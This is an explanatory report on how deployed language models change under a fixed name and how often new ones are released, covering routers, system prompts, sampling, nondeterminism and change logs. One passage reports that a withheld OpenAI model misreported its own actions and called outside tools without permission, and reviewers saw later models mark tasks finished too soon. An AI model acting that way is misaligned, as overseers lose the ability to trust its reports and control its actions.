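# How often deployed AI models change: release frequency, silent updates and outside oversight

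## What can change while a model keeps its name

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the weights by training the model, and a computer then uses them to produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A checkpoint is one saved state of the weights. Companies sell the use of a model through apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, and through an API (application programming interface), to which other people's programs send requests. In both cases the customer sees a name, such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and tends to assume it refers to one fixed thing.

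Much of what shapes a model's replies lies outside its weights, where the developer can change it without training or renaming anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists people who depend on a model staying the same: software developers who want to avoid sudden regressions, researchers who want to reproduce their results, and regulators who assess a model once and assume that the API will keep serving it.

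### The path of a message

When a user sends a message in a chat app, the provider's servers match the model's name to a particular set of weights. Some names are snapshots, which the provider presents as fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer version. The spelling of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's chat-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest are both aliases. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated chat-latest on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, to keep it in line with the model then in ChatGPT.

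In ChatGPT the message may also pass through a router, software that picks which model answers. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as "a single auto-switching system" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026) and then kept revising the switching. In September 2025 it began testing a safety router that could move a single sensitive message to another model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). In October OpenAI changed the routing of messages that showed acute distress. In December, The Decoder reported, it removed the automatic router for free users and those on the cheapest plan, who then got the fastest and cheapest model by default. Paying users still had a version of the router in mid-2026: under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, someone who selected Instant could get an answer from Thinking. That switching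 ended on September 14, 2026, according to the website AI Toolbox. The rules for which model answers therefore changed at least four times in about thirteen months, and a user who looked only at the label in the menu could have missed most of the changes.

The app then places a system prompt, a page or more of standing instructions, in front of the user's words. Claude's instructions cover its conduct and facts about Anthropic's products, and the company revises them from time to time. In Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the app prompt for Claude Opus 5 dated July 24, 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 among the newest models. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt dated November 9 lists Fable 5.2 and adds a description of voice mode. Those changes are harmless, but similar edits can have much larger effects. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents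 in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The company may also change the default reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, which users may never adjust themselves. OpenAI "periodically" adjusts the default thinking time of its reasoning models based on experiments. It tunes each model separately, so "Standard" on one model is not comparable with "Standard" on another.

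A model also runs inside a harness, the software that runs web searches, passes results back to the model, and shortens conversations that grow too long for the model. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code is a harness with a model inside it. Changing a small rule in the harness can change what the system is able to do. On October 7, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company restricted the page-fetching tool in its hosted agents to web addresses that had already appeared in the session, to make it harder for an attacker to smuggle data out. An agent could then no longer open a new address it had written itself, even if its underlying model had not changed.

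A model's weights give each candidate for the next token a score, and a sampling step uses those scores to choose one. Developers can also change this step without changing the weights. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carried a watermark. The watermark changed how the models pick words, but the model identifiers stayed the same. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* quotes the company's explanation that a secret key and the few preceding words, rather than an arbitrary random number, determine the next word. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on quality.

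Safety filters check the model's output. The filters described in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* are classifiers, smaller programs that check for misuse in biology and cybersecurity while the model is still writing. In higher-risk cases they can pause the reply while a larger model reviews the conversation, and the system can withhold the text. Anthropic's models show that this layer is separate from the weights. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline a request and Claude Mythos 5 has none. The app prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) states that the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, "share the same underlying model". One set of weights is therefore released under two names, with different refusals. If a filter became stricter, the model would seem more cautious to our subscriber.

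A provider may also change how a model's arithmetic is done, by moving the model to different hardware, swapping the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation), or quantizing the weights, which means storing them at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. Rounding the weights changes them slightly, so some answers will differ. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers might quantize quietly to save money, or switch to lighter models at peak hours, but they give no evidence that a particular company did so.

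### App and API

Programmers who call a model through the API bypass several of these layers, since they name the model, write the system prompt and usually set the effort level themselves. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's updates to its app prompts do not apply to the API. The provider still controls safety filters, sampling and hardware.

A snapshot therefore fixes less than it seems to. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but the promise doesn't cover the "serving infrastructure", which it says includes the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. Updates to this infrastructure occasionally change behavior slightly, and Anthropic says they are the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts to act differently. On this reading, the November watermark didn't break the promise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*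 goes further, saying that snapshots let a customer lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". The company lists a single undated name for the GPT-6 Astra model.

Results from the app and the API do not carry over to each other, even when the model names match. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation, but it released the new version only in the Chat part of ChatGPT and did not change the version behind Codex, its coding agent (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). From that day one name covered two models, so a researcher who wanted to use the API to test what ChatGPT subscribers were getting had to request chat-latest, which OpenAI updated the same day, instead of gpt-5.6-sol.

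### Weights do not learn between updates

Answering questions does not change a deployed model's weights, so the model itself does not pick up habits from its users or get tired, although people often talk about chatbots as if they did. Within a conversation, the model appears to remember because the app sends the earlier messages again with each new one. A "memory" feature that spans conversations stores text and adds it to the prompt. Developers may well use conversations to train a later version, but that version reaches users only when somebody deploys it.

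If the answers to the ibuprofen question shift and stay shifted, either somebody changed one of the layers or an input changed. For example, the web search may now return a different page, the date in the prompt may be later, or the memory feature may have stored a remark about kidney trouble. Search is especially awkward for testers because it can change a system's answers even when nobody has touched the system.

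### New models, announced changes and silent updates

Complaints that "the model changed" can refer to different events that call for different responses. The simplest is the release of a new model under a new name. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 under the identifier claude-fable-5-2. Programs set to use an earlier snapshot kept using it, and anyone who had tested the old model knew that the new one needed its own test.

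An announced change is harder to track when the model keeps its old name. In August, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol, and its post about the change said the model would give more focused answers, with tighter formatting and fewer factual errors. Subscribers who had settled on "GPT-5.6 Sol" in July got a different version in August without choosing it. A test report therefore needs to include the date and the product as well as the model's name, so that readers can tell which version was tested.

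A silent update changes what users are served under the same model name, without public notice at the time. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, the Extended thinking time too. OpenAI reported both changes in its release notes on February 4, twenty-five days later, the same day it restored Extended to its earlier level. For most of that time, subscribers who chose Extended for difficult questions got less thinking than before, and the release notes didn't explain why.

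The definition covers changes of any size, whether intended or not, so both the deliberate cut to Standard and the accidental cut to Extended count. A change still counts if it is disclosed later, because anyone who ran a test in the meantime has already recorded the results against the wrong description. Changes to some layers are silent by default. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of its core app prompt, which some chats use with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and outsiders would learn of an edit to those only if the company mentioned it or the model's behavior revealed it.

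### Why an unchanged model disagrees with itself

Inferring a change from behavior is difficult, because identical requests to an identical model often get different answers. One cause is deliberate. The sampling step normally draws the next token at random, in proportion to probabilities that depend on a setting called temperature. If z_i is the model's score for token i and T the temperature, then

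P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%, so at temperature 0 the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

Even with random sampling turned off, an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because servers process many users' requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects how the server splits up long sums, and computers round after each addition, so the order of adding can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer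 then follows from a different word. The company Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem to batching in September 2025, contrary to a popular theory that the cause was the order in which parallel processors happen to finish. In the passage that Willison (2025) excerpts, the company calls varying load the main reason why "nearly all" endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) are nondeterministic.

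Later that month the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, measured the effect on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports 50 trials per prompt under shifting batch conditions. A short prompt on its own gave three or four distinct outputs, and one of the longer prompts gave as many as 18. With kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, every prompt gave exactly one output. This fixed mode took between 24% and 55% longer in their runs, which gives commercial providers a reason to leave it off. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

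Besides batching, outputs can vary because successive requests may run on different chips, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. They found the same variation in a commercial service. Over two weeks in August 2025, they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x", and the probabilities it returned varied around a steady average. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, roughly measures how much the wording of answers varies by dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0 the share was 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7 it was about 0.99 for both, which means nearly every run produced a new text. This is a small study by one author, and its measure has limits. In thirty runs even a perfectly consistent model scores 0.03, and a harmless rewording counts as a new answer. The Llama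 figure is also somewhat puzzling, since Nicholson ran that model one request at a time with fixed random seeds, which should have removed both of the causes described above.

All this makes casual reports of drift nearly worthless as evidence. If a model asked about the ibuprofen advises caution 80% of the time and says it's fine the other 20%, somebody who asks once in June and once in July has a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of getting two different answers, even if nothing has changed. Testers therefore need a baseline for how much the model's answers normally vary. A tester who asks fifty times in June should expect about 40 cautions, give or take three or so. A July count of 37 would be within that range, while 25 would need an explanation. The baseline should also cover busy and quiet hours, since load affects the answers too. Testers can no longer count on being able to reduce the randomness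 by lowering the temperature setting. OpenAI does not let users of GPT-6 Astra set a temperature, and Anthropic warns that a request that sets one on Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail. Even a well-established shift shows only that something changed, not which layer changed.

### Why developers change live models

Companies explain changes most fully when the reason is safety. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to better recognize and respond to people in mental distress, with guidance from mental health experts. Safety can also be a reason to undo a change. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, meant to improve the length of answers, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

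Many of the smaller updates change a model's tone. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting only the system prompt, and in March it revised GPT-5.3 Instant to cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI cut thinking times in January because, it said, users preferred faster responses. Shorter thinking is also cheaper to serve, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason. Companies seldom cite cost when they change a live model. Where cost does seem to play a part, the change tends to look like rationing. For example, ChatGPT switched paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

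Developers also change models to repair them. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models processed images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Any image evaluations run in those three days had tested the models with the fault. Laws, or commitments close to law, can also require changes. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Anthropic is adding its watermark to models released before August 2, 2026, in line with commitments under a code of practice.

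## How often new models are released: counts from public release dates

The release of a new model under a new name is the easiest change to count, because developers announce it with a date. But nobody keeps an official register, and published counts differ by a factor of two to four, mainly because they use different criteria for which models to include.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, starting with GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and ending with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Segreto, who writes a newsletter on Substack, left out image, video and embedding models, and counted a family of models launched on one day as a single release. Across the seven labs, the mean gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Each lab released less often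 than that on its own. Anthropic's gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years.

A stricter count, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), covers 44 models from five labs since the start of 2023. It leaves out point releases (small version updates) "to avoid rewarding version-number inflation". It's hard to tell exactly what this rule excludes, since the count includes both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Over the year to June 2026, Anthropic released 6 models by this count, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2 and Meta none. Anthropic averaged one release every 61 days and OpenAI one every 73, roughly twice Segreto's gaps. SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating, as Anthropic's rate had about tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, and that the other three labs were not.

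The loosest count is Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a software-generated report based on a public release tracker. It covers 223 models from ten labs, large and small. These labs released one model every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, they released 55 models, or one every 3.9 days.

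These are hobbyist or commercial counts, and they contain mistakes. Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, but Segreto and SwiftAlerts both state that it had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. The first release came more than two months before SwiftAlerts published, and the second came a week before Segreto's cut-off. Adding both would barely change Segreto's average, but it would remove the apparent fifteen-month gap in Meta's releases.

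### A recount from Epoch AI's dates

The dates for Muse Spark come from the research group Epoch AI. It maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and publishes a release date for each model it has scored. The list is good enough to check the other counts up to August 13, 2026, though it doesn't include every model.

Segreto's recent Anthropic figures can be reproduced exactly from the public release dates. In 2025 Anthropic had six release dates, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24 to Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. The five gaps between them total 273 days, an average of 55 days. The first six dates of 2026 span 145 days, an average of 29 days per gap. Segreto apparently averages only the gaps that begin and end in the same calendar year, which leaves out the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the first release of 2026. Including that gap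 raises the 2026 average to 36 days.

The table shows the mean number of days between releases for Segreto's flagship models and, using the same averaging, for all models on Epoch's list. In the Epoch figures, models that a lab released on the same day count as one release.

| Lab | Models counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flagships | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| OpenAI | All listed | 47 | 35 | 31 |
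| Anthropic | Flagships | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Anthropic | All listed | 79 | 55 | 28 |
| Google (Gemini only) | All listed | 70 | 33 | 44 |

How much OpenAI's releases sped up depends on which ones are counted. The gap between them shrank by two-thirds between 2024 and 2026 if only flagships count, and by one-third if all releases do. OpenAI already released often in 2024, but many of those releases were small models or updates that kept their names, such as the August and November versions of GPT-4o. In November 2025, by contrast, it gave a new name, GPT-5.1, to a model that scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. A change in naming habits can therefore look like an acceleration. Anthropic's 2024 figure is also sensitive to what is counted, because the company had so few releases that year. Counting Claude 3 Haiku, a small model released a week after the larger Claude 3 models, cuts the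 average gap on Epoch's dates from 118 days to 79.

The counts even disagree on whether Google's releases sped up or slowed down in 2026. SwiftAlerts describes a nearly flat 2025 followed by rapid releases in spring 2026. Segreto reports that the gap between Google's releases widened in 2026. Epoch's dates also show a wider gap, because Google released Gemini models, many of them revisions of Gemini 2.5, on eleven separate days in 2025.

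A model's release date can be ambiguous. Epoch's data list December 20, 2024, as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 16, 2025, as the date of the version Epoch tested. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Epoch dates that model to July 9. When releases are about a month apart, a two-week disagreement over one date noticeably changes the measured gap.

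### How new labs shorten the industry's gap

Suppose that two labs each release a model every 60 days, at different times. A new model then appears somewhere every 30 days on average. If four more labs join at the same pace, one appears every 10 days, although no lab has sped up. In general, if lab i releases every g_i days, the industry-wide gap is

G = 1 / Σ_i (1/g_i)

July 2026 is a good example of this composition effect. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, each from a different lab. By Epoch's dates, xAI released its next model 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Meta released its next 27 days after Muse Spark 1.1, so each of these two labs went about a month between releases.

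The lab-level numbers in Segreto's post only partly support its claim that the industry figure is "largely a composition effect". Putting OpenAI's and Anthropic's gaps into the formula gives a combined gap of 55 days in 2024 and 16 days in 2026, a fall by a factor of 3.4. The gap for all seven labs fell from 29 days to 8, a factor of 3.6. Counting seven labs instead of two explains why the 2026 gap is 8 days rather than 16, but it explains little of the fall since 2024, because the two leading labs sped up almost as much as the whole group.

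It is less clear whether releases are still speeding up. Counting only a fixed group of labs removes the composition effect. Epoch's list has a release date from OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini every 23 days in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 13 in 2026 up to mid-August, so most of the shortening was over by the end of 2025. The investor Tunguz, using Artificial Analysis data on the major labs, also found a flat release rate from November 2025 onward. These results are hard to reconcile with a gap that halves every year, or with Segreto's extrapolation to daily releases around 2029 or 2030, which Segreto also distrusts.

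### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic kept up about the same pace after the end of Epoch's list, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Counting from Claude Opus 5 on July 24, the gaps between releases average 36 days, and any release missing from this count would make the average shorter. The gaps within each product line are longer. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, and Sonnet 5.5 came 90 days after Sonnet 5. Someone following all of the company's releases therefore has a new model to test every five weeks, or about once a quarter if they use only one of these lines.

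OpenAI had a busier autumn, releasing eight models on at least five dates in eleven weeks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra in September, then GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and the two GPT-6.2 models. The GPT-6.2 models came out on November 17, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were released on September 22. OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to November 5.

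GPT-6.1 Astra is missing from this sequence. OpenAI had planned to release it in October for both ChatGPT and Codex, but confirmed on September 28 that it was holding the model back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the model had got worse on two important tests. It did not always accurately report what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task, calling on outside tools or services without the user's clear permission.

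OpenAI had been slowing down for some weeks by then. On August 18, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first model with a Critical level of cyberattack capability, which meant stronger safeguards before release. By November 18, it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

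A count of release dates barely shows any of this, because a shelved model has no release date. The only trace is a longer wait for the next model in its line. GPT-6 Astra's successor, for example, arrived in mid-November instead of October. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing cheaper models, so a count that weights every launch equally shows it releasing models faster in the autumn than in the spring. The statement about slower releases probably holds for the most capable models but not for the catalogue as a whole.

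Even a precise launch date may not identify the version that reviewers tested. Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and marked tasks as finished too soon. Keverenge reports that OpenAI believes some of these reviewers missed its last-minute improvements. If so, their reviews describe a slightly different model from the one that went on sale.

### How long a model stays the best

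For someone choosing a model, the useful interval may be the time until a better one is released. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, March 8, 2024) lists four new models from four vendors, all released within four weeks and all near or above GPT-4 on benchmarks. By mid-2026 the top spot had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

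Epoch's list contains 17 record-setting models between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Eight of them were OpenAI models that took the record from another OpenAI model. Some margins were tiny. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, though a typical score is uncertain by two or three points. Globaia, a site that replots Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record has passed from one lab to another since GPT-4.

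Other measures give different intervals. Axios' *AI models' supersonic progress, in 120 slides* (2025) summarizes a slide report in which models typically stayed at the top of the usage charts for three weeks. Keenable's report tracks the gap between successive benchmark leaders, averaged over the last five. That gap fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Counting only gains of at least 3 points on Artificial Analysis' index, Tunguz puts the median gap at about three and a half months. So a model bought as "the best available" will probably remain the best for weeks, although a clearly better one may take a few months to arrive.

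### Why the gaps shortened

Segreto attributes some of the latest halving to labs shipping smaller point releases instead of saving their progress for an annual flagship. OpenAI's scores fit this explanation. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its models gained 11 points on Epoch's index over six numbered versions, slightly under 2 points each. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.6 Sol alone is nearly 6 points wide, so a typical step is smaller than the uncertainty in measuring it. As Segreto points out, a lab can make this switch only once, so the switch can't keep contributing as much.

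Competition would explain why labs made the switch when they did. In 2023 OpenAI had little reason to rush out a slightly better GPT-4, since no other lab had matched the original. By July 17, 2026, six labs had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index, up from two in early June. Segreto argues, without giving data, that a lab that slows down will lose its API revenue within a quarter. The timing does fit, since the gaps between releases fell sharply in 2025, after GPT-4 had lost its lead. But competition isn't the only factor. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI still waited seven weeks before releasing another Astra model.

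More money and computing power may well explain much of the increase in releases. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same curves as more exotic causes. It also cites more efficient use of hardware. FlashAttention-4, software for a core step of the model's arithmetic, reached 71% utilization on Nvidia's B200 chips in March 2026, and cheaper training allows more training runs. But funding doesn't guarantee frequent releases. Meta, one of the richest companies in the field, went a year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, then released three Muse models in four months.

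The explanation for faster releases that matters most for the future is that AI now speeds up the research behind the next AI. SwiftAlerts made its count to test a remark by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who wrote in June 2026 that the pace was visibly rising only at Anthropic and OpenAI, as one would expect if those two had begun to benefit from self-improvement. SwiftAlerts calls cadence "a proxy, not proof". A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so in the proposed loop the company uses its current model to help build the next one. Engineers at Anthropic use Claude Code to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI uses Codex in the same way.

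Release frequency is a poor proxy for progress in automated research. Alibaba, which neither SwiftAlerts nor Segreto counted, has nine release dates in 2026 on Epoch's list up to mid-August, compared with seven for Anthropic and six for OpenAI. Its count is higher because it releases many sizes of Qwen on different days, and few people would say it leads in automated research.

The labs' statements are better evidence, but they are mixed. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its own AI progress. At the end of November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major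 factor in the lab's recent gains. AI assistance probably shortens some stages of development, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether models are released sooner. The gaps between releases also shrank most in 2025, before any of these reports, and smaller steps between models and stronger rivals seem enough to explain most of that change.

### Why more releases need not mean faster progress

A shorter gap between releases can make progress look faster than it is. If a lab's research advances by a steady 12 points a year and it releases one model a year, each release is a jump of 12 points, and the best public model trails the lab's best work by an average of 6 points. If the lab releases a model every month, each jump is 1 point and the average lag is half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds an average of 5.5 points to the best public model's score, even though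 the research hasn't sped up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by preparing the data in four ways. The first has a point for each model that set a record, and the second has a point for each main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third uses the best score available on each day, which produces a staircase. The fourth joins consecutive records with straight lines and takes a value from them for every day. In the fourth version, the imaginary lab gets the same line, rising 12 points a year, whichever schedule it follows. When Epoch tested how well each fitted curve predicted later results, it averaged the errors by day as well as by release, so that a month with many launches did not count for more than a quiet one.

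The main finding held up under all four. Three of Epoch's four measures of capability had accelerated since 2023, and the change was best described as a break in the trend when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress was two to three times as fast after the break. The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before the break. Epoch warns that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where labs can train models intensively because computers can check the answers.

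Capabilities did start improving faster, but the pace of improvement rose less than the pace of releases. In its later analysis, with data from September 2026, Epoch found that the frontier had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, up from 6 points a year for earlier models. Over much the same period, Segreto's industry-wide gap between releases fell from 29 days to 8. If each release had brought a fixed amount of progress, the line would have curved steeply upward. Because it stayed straight, each release added less progress on average as releases became more frequent.

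The latest scores may depart from that line. Epoch's trend, extended to mid-November 2026, reaches 168, with a 90% range up to 174. Globaia lists the current record as 174, at the very top of that range. The comparison is rough because scores shift whenever Epoch refits the index (GPT-4 is at 122 on Globaia and 126 in Epoch's September table), and one high score could reflect either a faster trend or an unusually good model.

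Many releases don't aim at the frontier, so the number of releases can grow with little gain in the highest capability available. Keverenge describes GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as attempts to deliver flagship-level performance at a fraction of the price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the two models partly as a way to get better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. On one test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to company figures that Rojas cites.

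## What developers disclose between releases: change logs and published system prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep dated public change logs, and Anthropic also publishes some of its system prompts. Outsiders can count the log entries to see how often a company reports changing a model between releases, but the company may change the model more often than that.

### A year of OpenAI's model log

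OpenAI announces changes to its models in its Model Release Notes. The log has 26 entries for the twelve months to November 24, 2026, an average of one every two weeks. The first sixteen come from OpenAI's page as it stood in August, and the other ten come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy on a website that collects software announcements. The two sources overlap from March 18 to August 18 and contain the same five entries for that period.

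| Kind of entry | Entries | One every |
|---|---|---|
| New models | 9 | 46 days |
| Changes in behavior under an existing name | 6 | 61 days |
| Retirements | 6 | 61 days |
| Changes to the Model Spec | 3 | 122 days |
| Other | 2 | – |

The intervals are 365 days divided by the number of entries, counting the GPT-6.2 launch once although it got two entries. Sorting the entries takes some judgment. For instance, OpenAI titled its March 3 entry "GPT-5.3 Instant Update", but it counts as a new model because the model had a new name. Editing the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, doesn't change any deployed model, and the entries give no date by which a particular model will follow the new text.

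Six undercounts the changes in behavior because the February 4 entry covers three: the cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking times on January 10, another small cut on February 3, and the restoration of the Extended setting a day later. Three more changes appear only in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate log for the app. They affected GPT-5.5 Instant on June 24, GPT-5.6 Sol on August 6 and GPT-6 Pro on October 16. The total is at least eleven in twelve months, or one every 33 days, without counting changes to voice, memory, search or routing. OpenAI released new models about as often in 2026, so someone who tests ChatGPT only when a new model comes out will miss roughly half of the announced changes.

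Neither log is complete. The model log has no entry for the launch of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 Instant, and Releasebot's copy has none for GPT-6 Astra. The ChatGPT log includes all three launches, but as of October 30 it lacked the October 29 update to GPT-6, which made answers shorter and less flattering for some users. The ChatGPT log is also crowded, and GPT-6.1 Sol is one of sixteen items dated September 29, including a note-taking plugin and a $500-a-month subscription.

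### Two typical updates

On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context. Unusually, OpenAI specified that the change was to the system prompt, but it published neither the old prompt nor the new one, so outsiders couldn't see which instruction caused a change in tone. OpenAI reminded users that they could choose other preset styles but didn't mention a way to keep the old default.

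On May 28 OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API "to improve response style and quality". The answers were supposed to be easier to read, more natural in everyday conversation, and less often too long or full of bullet points. Anyone who had saved answers from earlier in May could check the length and formatting by counting words and bullets, but it would be much harder to check whether the model had become "more natural". OpenAI gave no figures and did not say whether it had retrained the model or only changed its instructions. The same update removed canvas, a tool for editing documents and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking.

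ChatGPT users had three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, all under the same name, in 50 days. The model became ChatGPT's default on May 5, and OpenAI changed it on May 28 and again on June 24. The June change was meant to make it better at working out the goal behind a question and at following several requirements at once.

None of the six behavior entries in the model log gives a test result, but when OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol on August 6, it published figures in a separate post. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers containing at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. That is useful to a subscriber who had been using GPT-5.5 Instant, but it doesn't measure the effect of the update, which would require comparing the August version of Sol with the July version.

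### Retirement notices

When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, it moves existing conversations to a newer one. After it removed GPT-5.1 on March 11, 2026, for example, that model's conversations continued with GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's general rule is to keep a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor comes out, and it removed GPT-5.1 exactly 90 days after releasing GPT-5.2.

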